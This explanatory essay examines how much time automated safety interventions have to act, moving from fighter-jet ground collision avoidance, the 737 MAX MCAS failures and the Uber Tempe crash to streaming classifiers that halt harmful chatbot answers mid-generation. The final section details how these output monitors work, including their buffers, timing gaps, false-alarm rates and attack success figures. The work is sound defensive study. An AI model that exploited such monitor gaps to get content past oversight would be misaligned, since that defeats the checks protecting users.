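The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on American fighters warns the pilot and, if the pilot doesn't respond, flies the recovery itself. NASA began work on it in 1997 and developed it with the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin. The US Air Force has it on the F-16, and Lockheed Martin began to install it on the F-35 in 2019. The system repeats the same calculation throughout the flight:

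1. It finds the aircraft's position on a terrain map and reads its speed, bank and angle of descent.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, by rolling upright and pulling up.
3. It compares that path with the terrain below and ahead, plus a buffer for errors.
4. If the path clears the terrain, it leaves the pilot in control and calculates again. If almost no room remains, it starts the recovery.
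5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

The trigger is therefore the point of no return itself, moved slightly earlier by the buffer. An invented example shows how late it can be. A fighter dives at 30 degrees and 600 feet per second (about 355 knots), so it loses 300 feet of height every second. It needs one second to roll upright and begin the pull. During the pull its path curves upwards in an arc, and the height it loses is approximately:

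height lost in the pull = speed² ÷ upward acceleration × (1 − cosine of the dive angle)

After offsetting gravity, a 5 g pull leaves about 4 g, or 129 feet per second squared, to bend the aircraft's path. The aircraft loses about 375 feet of altitude during the pull and another 300 feet in the second before it. A buffer of 125 feet brings the total to 800 feet. If a pilot has to respond to an alarm first, each second of response time adds 300 feet.

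| Who starts the recovery | Response time allowed | Height at the trigger | Time to impact at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | 0 s | 800 ft | 2.7 s |
| Pilot | 5 s | 2,300 ft | 7.7 s |
| Slow pilot | 10 s | 3,800 ft | 12.7 s |

Suppose pilots practise attacks in this dive and routinely pull out at 1,500 feet. An alarm set at 2,300 feet would sound falsely on every pass. The automatic system would not activate, because the dive becomes shallower as the pilot pulls up, which reduces the height needed to recover. The later trigger, at 800 feet, separates dangerous dives from ordinary ones much better because an attentive pilot would already have acted by then.

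The alarm at 2,300 feet also comes too late for any pilot who takes 8 seconds to respond, because the aircraft hits the ground after 7.7 seconds. Raising it to 3,800 feet would protect that pilot but would cause even more false alarms. No alarm height is enough for a pilot who has lost consciousness, which can happen in a hard turn, but Auto-GCAS can still save that pilot.

The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with reducing the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots, but showing how large the effect is would require comparing accident rates before and after installation. The trigger's logic is easier to check because it follows from the geometry of the recovery.

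Acting at the last moment works only when the recovery is quick and predictable. An aircraft that could pull only 2 g would lose about 1,500 feet recovering from the same dive, instead of 375, so the system would have to act nearly 4 seconds earlier and would interrupt more ordinary flying. The buffer in the example lasts less than half a second, so the system also needs an accurate map and position. If an automatic system acts on wrong data, the pilot has to detect and correct the error, so human response time matters again.

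### The four-second assumption on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. To counter this, Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

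On 29 October 2018, a false reading caused MCAS to push the nose of Lion Air flight 610 down repeatedly after take-off from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing all 157 on board.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It assumed that pilots would recognise the movement as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they train for, and follow the procedure, which includes switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, puts the assumed response time at four seconds and traces it to FAA guidance. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) gives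 no number, but describes an assumption that pilots would take "immediate action" to reduce the extra force on the controls.

Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds helped justify designing MCAS without a second sensor. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second of four levels, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* gives the assumed reaction time as one reason for this rating. According to the House committee, Boeing's assessment did not rate the failure as hazardous enough to require a second sensor.

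A joint panel from several aviation authorities examined the certification after the crashes and found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how fast pilots recognise and react to a fault. It also pointed out that pilots in real accidents can take much longer than the guidance for test flights suggests.

### One slow pilot in the simulator

Boeing had evidence of slower responses six years before the first crash. In an email of 1 November 2012, an engineer described simulator tests of a runaway stabiliser during a wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre in which the turn steadily tightens. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, recognised the problem and reacted in about 4 seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds to reach the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic", because the pilot could no longer control the aircraft's excessive speed.

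The point of no return for that manoeuvre lay between those two response times. A design that relied on a response within 4 seconds had a margin of perhaps a few seconds, and one of the two pilots tested exceeded it. Two pilots are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and a wind-up turn is more demanding than the flights that crashed, but the result justified testing more crews. The engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the rating to catastrophic, on the assumption that some pilots would not recognise the fault quickly enough.

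Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. In them, it put the typical reaction time at about 4 seconds and rated the failure in the turn "hazardous" when pilots reacted that quickly. It also noted that the failure was catastrophic if they took more than 10 seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing could find no record of having shared the documents. The committee acknowledged that the rules didn't require Boeing to do so. Two senior managers of the 737 MAX programme told the committee's staff that they hadn't known about the slow response either.

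### Several alarms from one fault

The simulator tests that supported Boeing's hazard rating also left out much of what a crew would experience. The NTSB found that Boeing moved the stabiliser at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would, and watched how pilots responded. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the force on the control column and notice the nose dropping. Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause the movement, so the other alerts triggered by that failure did not appear.

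On the real flights, the false reading set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Both crews also received alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed, and the Ethiopian crew received a general caution. The same fault caused all these warnings, but they called for different procedures and none identified MCAS. The pilots had to work out which problem to handle first while holding the nose up. The House committee notes that a runaway stabiliser, the fault Boeing expected them to recognise, doesn't normally produce this mixture of warnings.

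A single response time also doesn't describe what the crews did. Pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it started again 5 seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. On Lion Air 610, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew countered every movement, though not fully at the end. They never used the cutout switches, which would have stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser.

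On the Ethiopian flight, the first automatic stabiliser movement lasted 9 seconds. The captain's first trim input came about 12 seconds after the movement began and corrected only part of the change. After a second movement the crew used the cutout switches, but by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before the crash the electric trim was working again, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. MCAS activated once more and the nose dropped. The delay used up time and also made the recovery harder, so the two parts of the required lead time were not independent.

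A different crew had survived the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft the day before. They too countered several movements before using the cutout switches, which they did with the help of a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, according to the House committee. That flight shows recovery was possible, but it hardly supports a design that requires two pilots to diagnose the fault within 4 seconds.

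### Boeing's reply and the other causes

Boeing told the House committee that its engineers and pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activation caused by a faulty sensor, but had decided against a redesign because crews could manage it with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". In a presentation to the FAA after the first crash, Boeing said its staff had judged repeated activations no worse than a single one. Yet in June 2016 a Boeing engineer had written that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", although he didn't consider this a safety problem. Boeing told the NTSB that its assumptions followed FAA guidance and that it used them for all its aircraft models. CBS News reports that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

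The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the investigators addressed the gap between how pilots were assumed to react and how they did, and did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. The House committee reached a broader conclusion, blaming design flaws, wrong assumptions about pilots, and management failures at both Boeing and the FAA.

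Several of those causes were unrelated to the four seconds. Most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. The alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors didn't work on most of the aircraft. The captain of the earlier Lion Air flight did not record that his crew had used the cutout switches, so the next crew lacked a valuable clue. Boeing had also extended MCAS to lower speeds and given it more power over the stabiliser. Aviation Week reports that Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments after this change, whereas the NTSB notes that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator and left the rating unchanged. Both may be right if Boeing repeated the simulator test but not the full assessment.

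MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors. If it had compared both and shut down when they disagreed, neither false reading would have started the sequence, and the pilots' response time would not have mattered. A more realistic response time in the assessment could still have helped indirectly, by raising the hazard rating and therefore the demand for a second sensor.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers repeat such assessments with every alert a fault could produce, and that aircraft show crews which action to take first when several alerts sound together. It also recommended that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots' responses. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make an error with a particular design.

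## Automated cars that hand control back to the driver

These cars drive themselves only under certain conditions, such as on a motorway in clear weather. When the car detects that it is leaving those conditions, or that a component has failed, it issues a takeover request, an alarm that signals the driver to resume control. Drivers get much less training than the pilots in the 737 MAX simulator, and in some automated cars they may be watching a film when the alarm sounds.

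Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3 the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request. The driver therefore doesn't know what is on the road when the request comes, so the car must issue it early enough for the driver to find out.

### The ten-second rule

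UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* sets the international rules for one such system, automated lane keeping, in which the car controls its own speed and position on motorway-type roads. UNECE is the United Nations commission that hosts negotiations on common vehicle standards. The original 2021 version of the regulation applied at up to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, records the amendments that raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023.

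After a takeover request, the car keeps driving itself while it waits for the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately. During the manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally in its own lane. UNECE also requires the car to suspend whatever the driver is watching on its built-in displays as soon as the request starts.

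If the car knows where the conditions it can drive in will end, for example at a motorway exit, it must issue the takeover request early enough to stop before that point without the driver's help. At 130 km/h, a car that starts braking 10 seconds after the request has already covered 361 metres. Braking at a moderate 4 metres per second squared takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. The request must therefore come at least 19 seconds and 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, about 14 seconds and 200 metres are enough.

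The car can't give 10 seconds' notice of something it has only just detected. A radar with a range of 180 metres detects a stationary obstacle 5 seconds before a car travelling at 130 km/h would reach it. The car must therefore be able to brake for the obstacle without the driver's help, and the 10 seconds are useful only if the car can still drive safely while the driver prepares to take over.

### How quickly drivers take over

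*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. It defined takeover time as the time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, and these averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

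The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the tasks were so different. Drivers took less than a second when they had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

Drivers generally take longer when they have more time. An earlier review of 25 studies by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found this pattern for the four most common warning times:

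| Warning time | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

The extra 4 seconds between the shortest and the longest warning added 1.9 seconds to the takeover time and 2.1 seconds to the time left afterwards. Takeover time therefore depends partly on lead time, so a designer calculating the required lead time can't assume that drivers who respond to a 3-second warning in 1.14 seconds will respond as quickly to a 7-second one. A slower takeover is not necessarily a problem, because drivers with more time often use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against treating a short average takeover time as a design target.

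Distraction also slows drivers' takeover, but how much depends on the task. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time*, Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts tasks by whether they occupy the eyes, the ears, the hands or the mind. In the experiments compared, holding a device such as a phone added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Listening and mentally demanding tasks had no significant effect in their statistical model. One likely reason that holding a device causes a longer delay is that the driver has to put it down and reach for the wheel, which can take longer than noticing and processing the request.

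In a handful of studies, drivers responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request to take over, which they can easily miss while reading.

Two smaller reviews give some support for the 10 seconds in the UN regulation. One concluded that less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver. The other concluded that 10 seconds is adequate, though the driver's condition and the traffic also matter. Zhang and colleagues have a much larger collection but decline to recommend a safe warning time based on it.

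### Hands on the wheel before understanding

A driver asked to take over has to look up, find the relevant vehicles, judge what is about to happen, choose an action and carry it out. Researchers can time when the driver looks at the road and takes the wheel, but neither measurement shows that the driver understands the traffic. A driver can grab the wheel within a second out of habit and only then notice a lorry in the next lane.

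A short takeover time doesn't show that the driver responded safely. Many studies measure takeover time up to the point when the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10%, and a startled jerk at the wheel can meet that criterion just as a considered lane change can. Several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but hazardously, braking or steering severely.

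Experimenters who measure only response time can reach the wrong conclusion about an alarm. Requests to take over that indicate where the danger is did not make drivers respond any sooner on average, but they might still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre, which response time doesn't measure. Similarly, a car that switches off its automation at the first touch of the wheel may hand control to a driver who hasn't yet looked at the road.

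### The slowest drivers

Suppose two cars each give 1,000 drivers a 10-second warning. In the first car, 990 drivers take 2 seconds to respond and the other 10, who have dozed off, take 20. In the second, everyone takes 4 seconds. The first car has the better average, at 2.18 seconds compared with 4, but 10 of its drivers respond too late, while none do in the second.

The spread of 1.45 seconds in the meta-analysis describes differences between group averages rather than between people, so it can't show how many such drivers there are. Zhang and colleagues found that groups with longer averages also had more variation between drivers, so an average gives some information about the slow responses. But they warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep.

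Experiments are also poorly suited to finding those cases. Many of the studies had about 20 participants, and a group that size has only a 2% chance of including a response so slow that it occurs once in 1,000 takeovers. Some drivers never reacted, and the reported averages exclude them. Practice also shortens response times. Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover, and most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions. An owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for months may respond more like a first-time participant. But a simulator poses no real danger, so some people may respond more slowly in one than on a road.

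The minimum-risk manoeuvre protects drivers who would not take over within any practical warning time. It has the same purpose as the automatic recovery in fighter aircraft, which can save a pilot who has lost consciousness. The manoeuvre protects less completely, though, because the stopped car may still be hit from behind.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system. Uber employed an operator to sit at the wheel, watch the road and intervene in an emergency, so she was supposed to be as attentive as the driver of a level 2 car. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

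| Time before impact | Speed | What the system recorded or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object; the software treats it as stationary |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle, stationary |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane |
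| 3.8–2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible; a one-second delay begins |
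| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator turns the wheel |

The sensors worked, but the software failed to predict where the pedestrian was going because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed. It needed at least two positions to calculate a direction of travel, so each change forced it to start again. Until it had them, it treated her as stationary or predicted that she would move as objects of that class usually do, such as by following the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because Uber had not programmed that goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

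Uber had added the one-second delay because its engineers were concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. In an emergency, the system waited for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

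### Where the 5.6 seconds went

| Part of the time | Length | What used it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 to 1.2 s before impact | 4.4 s | Software that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and did not expect her to cross |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s before impact | 1.0 s | The delay intended to prevent false alarms |
| 0.2 s before impact to impact | 0.2 s | An alert to the operator and a planned gradual slowdown |

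The failure to predict her path mattered more than the delay, although the delay is the most striking of the three. Uber had limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to build up only gradually. Based on the recorded speeds, the system would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop in time within those limits, but it detected the emergency a second after that.

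Without the delay, the limits would still have left the car hitting her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. If Uber had also let the braking force build up four times as fast, as it did after the crash, the speed at impact would have been about 23 mph. (These estimates assume that the brakes respond perfectly.)

Slowing down might have been enough to avoid the collision, since it would have given the pedestrian more time to get clear. Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, might have done this. Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movement, with its system braking from 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a closed-track test with a crash dummy also showed that the standard car could avoid the collision or greatly reduce the impact speed. Uber had switched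 the system off because its radars and Volvo's might interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise conflicting commands.

The alert to the operator had almost no chance of working. About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control 3 seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging, which is close to the average in the takeover experiments. The NTSB estimates that stopping at full braking took another 2.1 seconds. She therefore needed about 5 seconds of warning, even without a safety margin, but the alert gave her 0.2 seconds. An alert at the moment the system recognised the emergency would still have given her only 1.2 seconds.

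Uber's plan depended on the operator noticing danger without an alert. NTSB calculates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before it. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she kept the phone.

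The NTSB attributes part of this to Uber. People who supervise a reliable automated system tend to become less watchful, and Uber had removed the second employee from each car. It recorded the operators on camera but rarely checked the recordings. After the crash, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds. The chime sounds before any hazard has appeared, so it can restore the operator's attention while there is still time to act.

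Uber also phased out the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. This suggests the delay had been unnecessary, but the new tests ran at no more than 25 mph, whereas the Tempe car had been travelling at up to 45 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the collision. The engineers knew what had gone wrong when they revised the software, so the simulation is weaker evidence of how it would handle hazards they had not yet encountered.

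### The time limit for a fault

No component failed in Tempe. For cases in which one does, ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has its own version of the time budget. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives the standard's definition of the fault-tolerant time interval: the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. It assumes that no safety mechanism intervenes. Because it is the shortest time in which the fault could become dangerous, it is also the longest time that the protection may take:

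detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

The interval starts when the fault occurs, so unlike lead time, it includes detection latency. Reaction time runs from detection until the car reaches a safe state or switches to a temporary backup.

In a hypothetical example, a fault in a car's power steering could push it out of its lane in 400 milliseconds. The electronics test the steering every 50 milliseconds. A single bad reading may be electrical noise, so the designer requires three in a row before the system declares a fault, which takes up to 150 milliseconds. Cutting power to the steering motor takes another 100, which brings the total to 250 and leaves a margin of 150. If the designer required six bad readings to reduce false alarms further, detection could take 300 milliseconds and the total could reach 400, so the protection might come too late. Uber's one-second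 delay was also meant to reduce false alarms, but it used nearly all the remaining time.

The interval is hard to determine, so a figure in milliseconds can look more exact than it is. A brake fault, for instance, may cause no danger until the driver brakes, so engineers have to consider the situation in which harm could follow soonest. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* reports that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but rely on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event begins. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) adds that the standard requires them to divide the interval appropriately but offers very little guidance on how to do so.

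Few drivers could take over within 400 milliseconds, even if they were already watching the road. ISO 26262 therefore allows a period of emergency operation, in which a backup controls the car until it reaches a safe state. In the steering example, the backup has to take over within that time. If the car is travelling at 130 km/h and the driver never responds, the backup then has to steer for about 19 seconds, with 10 seconds spent waiting for the driver and 9 seconds stopping the car.

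## Stopping a harmful answer while it is being written

Like the protection in the steering example, a chatbot's monitor often has less than a second to act. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chatbots usually show each token as soon as the model produces it. Suppose a user asks how to make a weapon and the model starts to explain. A classifier, here a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless, has to stop the answer before the user can read the useful part.

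Software can withhold the next token without waiting for a person to decide, so detection takes nearly all of the time, and response and recovery take almost none.

### Checking the finished answer or the growing one

An operator can hold back an answer until a classifier has checked all of it. The classifier then has all the evidence, but if the model writes 80 tokens a second, the reader waits 10 seconds for an 800-token answer. If the operator instead shows the text as it is written and checks it at the end, the reader has seen the whole answer before the classifier can flag it. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "full detection" for checking only the finished answer. In "partial detection", the classifier checks the answer as it is written and can stop it midway.

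The simplest form of partial detection repeatedly runs an ordinary classifier on everything written so far. With a check every 32 tokens, an 800-token answer needs 25 checks, and the classifier reads 10,400 tokens, 13 times the length of the answer. A streaming classifier avoids this by keeping its earlier computations and processing only each new token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team that develops the Qwen language models, compares both methods. Processing time rose almost in proportion to the length of the answer with the streaming classifier, and much faster with repeated checking.

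*SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking at the end of each sentence, because checking at every token often means judging a fragment that doesn't yet mean anything. The drawback is a longer wait between checks when the model writes a long sentence.

### How much text to hold back

To keep unchecked text from the reader, the operator needs a buffer, a short stretch of text that the model has written but the reader can't see yet. Suppose the classifier runs every 32 tokens and takes 0.2 seconds, while the model writes 80 tokens a second.

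| Time since the model began writing | Tokens written | Event | Tokens held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 s | 32 | First check starts | 32 |
| 0.6 s | 48 | First check ends; 32 tokens appear | 48, then 16 |
| 0.8 s | 64 | Second check starts | 32 |
| 1.0 s | 80 | Second check ends; 32 more appear | 48, then 16 |

The model writes another 16 tokens during each check, so the buffer must hold up to 48 tokens, or 0.6 seconds of text:

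tokens held back = tokens between checks + writing speed × duration of a check

The reader sees the first words 0.6 seconds late, but the delay doesn't grow as the answer continues. Checking every 8 tokens would reduce the buffer to 24 tokens but would require four times as many checks.

This 48-token buffer only ensures that the classifier has checked every token before the reader sees it. If the classifier needs another 100 tokens to recognise the harm, the buffer has to hold 148 tokens, or 1.85 seconds of text. When harm is hard to recognise, the number of tokens the classifier needs therefore matters more than the speed of each check.

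A buffer also lets the system correct an answer instead of refusing the request. The Qwen team combined its classifier with a 40-token buffer and a method that discards the unsafe text and has the model try again, up to five times. On a test of mostly harmful requests, the share of answers that another model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Readers waited an average of 70 extra tokens, which is 0.9 seconds at 80 tokens a second. With this method, a false alarm causes a short delay and a rewritten passage. Pausing an agent similarly makes a false alarm less disruptive.

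### Training a classifier on unfinished text

Most training data has a single label for each answer, harmful or harmless, so the labels don't show which parts of an answer are harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two answers that share a harmless opening, but only one goes on to become harmful. If training applies each answer's label to all its tokens, the opening is labelled harmful in one answer and harmless in the other. The classifier then learns to give this harmless opening a 50% chance of being harmful.

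Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) on whole answers. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it read them in full, but 36.8% when it checked them as they were being written. The rate was higher even though the researchers had tuned its settings for partial answers and required ten suspicious tokens before an alarm.

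Repeated checks also create more chances for error. If a classifier wrongly flagged one token in 1,000, and the errors were independent, a harmless answer of 800 tokens would have a 55% chance of triggering a false alarm. The real figure would be lower because errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together. Designers still need a rule that ignores isolated mistakes.

For their Streaming Content Monitor, Li and colleagues built a dataset of 29,000 questions and answers with a label for each word. They used a language model to mark the harmful sentences, then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. The monitor learns to judge both each token and the whole answer, with a penalty if the two judgements conflict. Its 7-billion-parameter version stops the answer after four harmful tokens.

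The Qwen team looked for the token at which an answer becomes unsafe. It had several models continue the text from each point, and marked a point as a candidate if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe. Models sometimes produce harmful continuations of a harmless opening, so a candidate counted only if another model also classified the text so far as unsafe. In use, the classifier raises an alarm after it labels two tokens in a row unsafe.

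Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, also generate continuations, but train their monitor, StreamGuard, to predict the average harmfulness of those continuations. If 12 of the 16 continuations from a given point in the text are clearly harmful and 4 are clearly harmless, they train it to predict a risk of 0.75, even if the text so far contains nothing dangerous. StreamGuard can therefore raise an alarm before the harmful part begins, whereas a classifier that detects only unsafe text already written gets all its lead time from the buffer.

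Cunningham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic keep the label for the whole exchange, but in training they give the most weight to the tokens that look most harmful, so a harmless opening has almost no influence. They also average the score over 16 tokens during training, which prevents one odd token from causing an alarm. This averaging may slow detection slightly, since 16 tokens take 0.2 seconds to write at 80 tokens a second.

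### How early the alarms come

The table gives results for the largest version of each published monitor and for Anthropic's final system. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful answers a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Monitor | Timing of the alarm | Accuracy | False alarms | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | After 18% of the answer on average | 97.2% of harmful answers caught | 2.3% of harmless answers | A 7-billion-parameter model reads each token |
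| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | By the end of the first unsafe sentence in 89.9% of cases | F1 of 80.4 | 4.6% of harmless answers worded like harmful ones | An 8-billion-parameter model reads each token |
| StreamGuard | By the end of the first unsafe sentence in 92.6% of cases | F1 of 81.9 | 4.5% of the same answers | An 8-billion-parameter model reads each token |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | No figure reported | One serious failure in about 198,000 attempts to defeat it | At most 0.05% of real queries | About 1% extra |

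Only the Qwen3Guard and StreamGuard figures, which Kavumba and colleagues compiled, come from the same tests. The Qwen team found that the streaming version of Qwen3Guard scored about two points lower than the version that checks finished answers, which is a small loss in exchange for being able to intervene midway.

The Streaming Content Monitor caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens, and over 80% within the first 30%. The harmful answers in the dataset average about 416 words, so 18% of an average answer is roughly 75 words, all of which would reach the reader without a buffer. Those 75 words may do all the damage in a hateful message, but may be only the introduction to long technical instructions. The share of an answer written before the alarm therefore doesn't show whether the alarm came before the harm, particularly as the harmful words in this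 dataset are spread about evenly from beginning to end.

The Qwen team's test comes closer because it measures from the point where the harm begins. People marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and in about 86% of them the classifier's first alarm fell within that sentence. Kavumba and colleagues also count earlier alarms as on time, which is one reason their figure for Qwen3Guard is higher. They add that the marked sentence was the first in 91% of the answers. The test therefore provides little evidence about answers that start harmlessly and become dangerous later. It also contains only harmful answers, and timing results mean little without the false alarm rate, because a monitor that raised an alarm at the first word of every answer would score 100% for timing.

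Accuracy figures often ignore timing. The comparisons in *NExT-Guard* (2026) count a harmful answer as caught if the streaming monitor raises an alarm at any point in the answer, even at the last token. Cunningham and colleagues used the same rule in one of their tests and note that it may underestimate how often attacks succeed. Their live tests used a better measure, the amount of useful detail in the answers. They counted it as a serious failure if a single attack method obtained answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

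### False alarms in ordinary use

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful and the Streaming Content Monitor checks 100,000 answers. At the rates in the table, it would catch 97 of the 100 harmful answers but also stop about 2,280 harmless ones, so about 24 of every 25 answers it stopped would be harmless. The published accuracy doesn't show this high share of false alarms because about 44% of the answers in the dataset were harmful.

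Li and colleagues let operators set how many harmful tokens trigger a stop. In their test, raising this number from one to ten increased the share of alarms that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers caught from about 99% to 91%. A children's service might choose a low number and a customer helpline a higher one.

Anthropic's system would refuse at most 50 of the same 100,000 queries, or 0.05%. Its task is easier in one respect, because it screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is better evidence about false alarms than a balanced test set.

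The system does this in two stages. First, a linear probe screens every exchange. It multiplies activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each token, by learned weights and adds up the results. If the total is high enough, a separate language model checks the exchange, and the system combines both scores. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this second check. Because a false alarm from the probe leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the operator can set the probe's threshold low enough to catch weak signs early.

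The probe needs very little extra computation because the main model has already computed the activations. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to computing, down from 23.7% for the first generation, which also refused 0.38% more harmless queries.

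*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Google's models, in which the probe decides clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on more cases lowered the error rate up to a point, after which it rose again.

### Predicting the answer before it begins

The earliest check reads only the user's question, but a suspicious question doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. The Qwen team notes that some test sets label borderline questions as safe because the model may still answer them responsibly. A monitor that blocks every such question can't tell whether the model was about to refuse or comply.

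Monitors can have more time with the many newer models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning at 80 tokens a second and the reader can't see them, a monitor has up to 25 seconds before the answer starts. That allows a much slower and more careful check than a 0.6-second buffer does.

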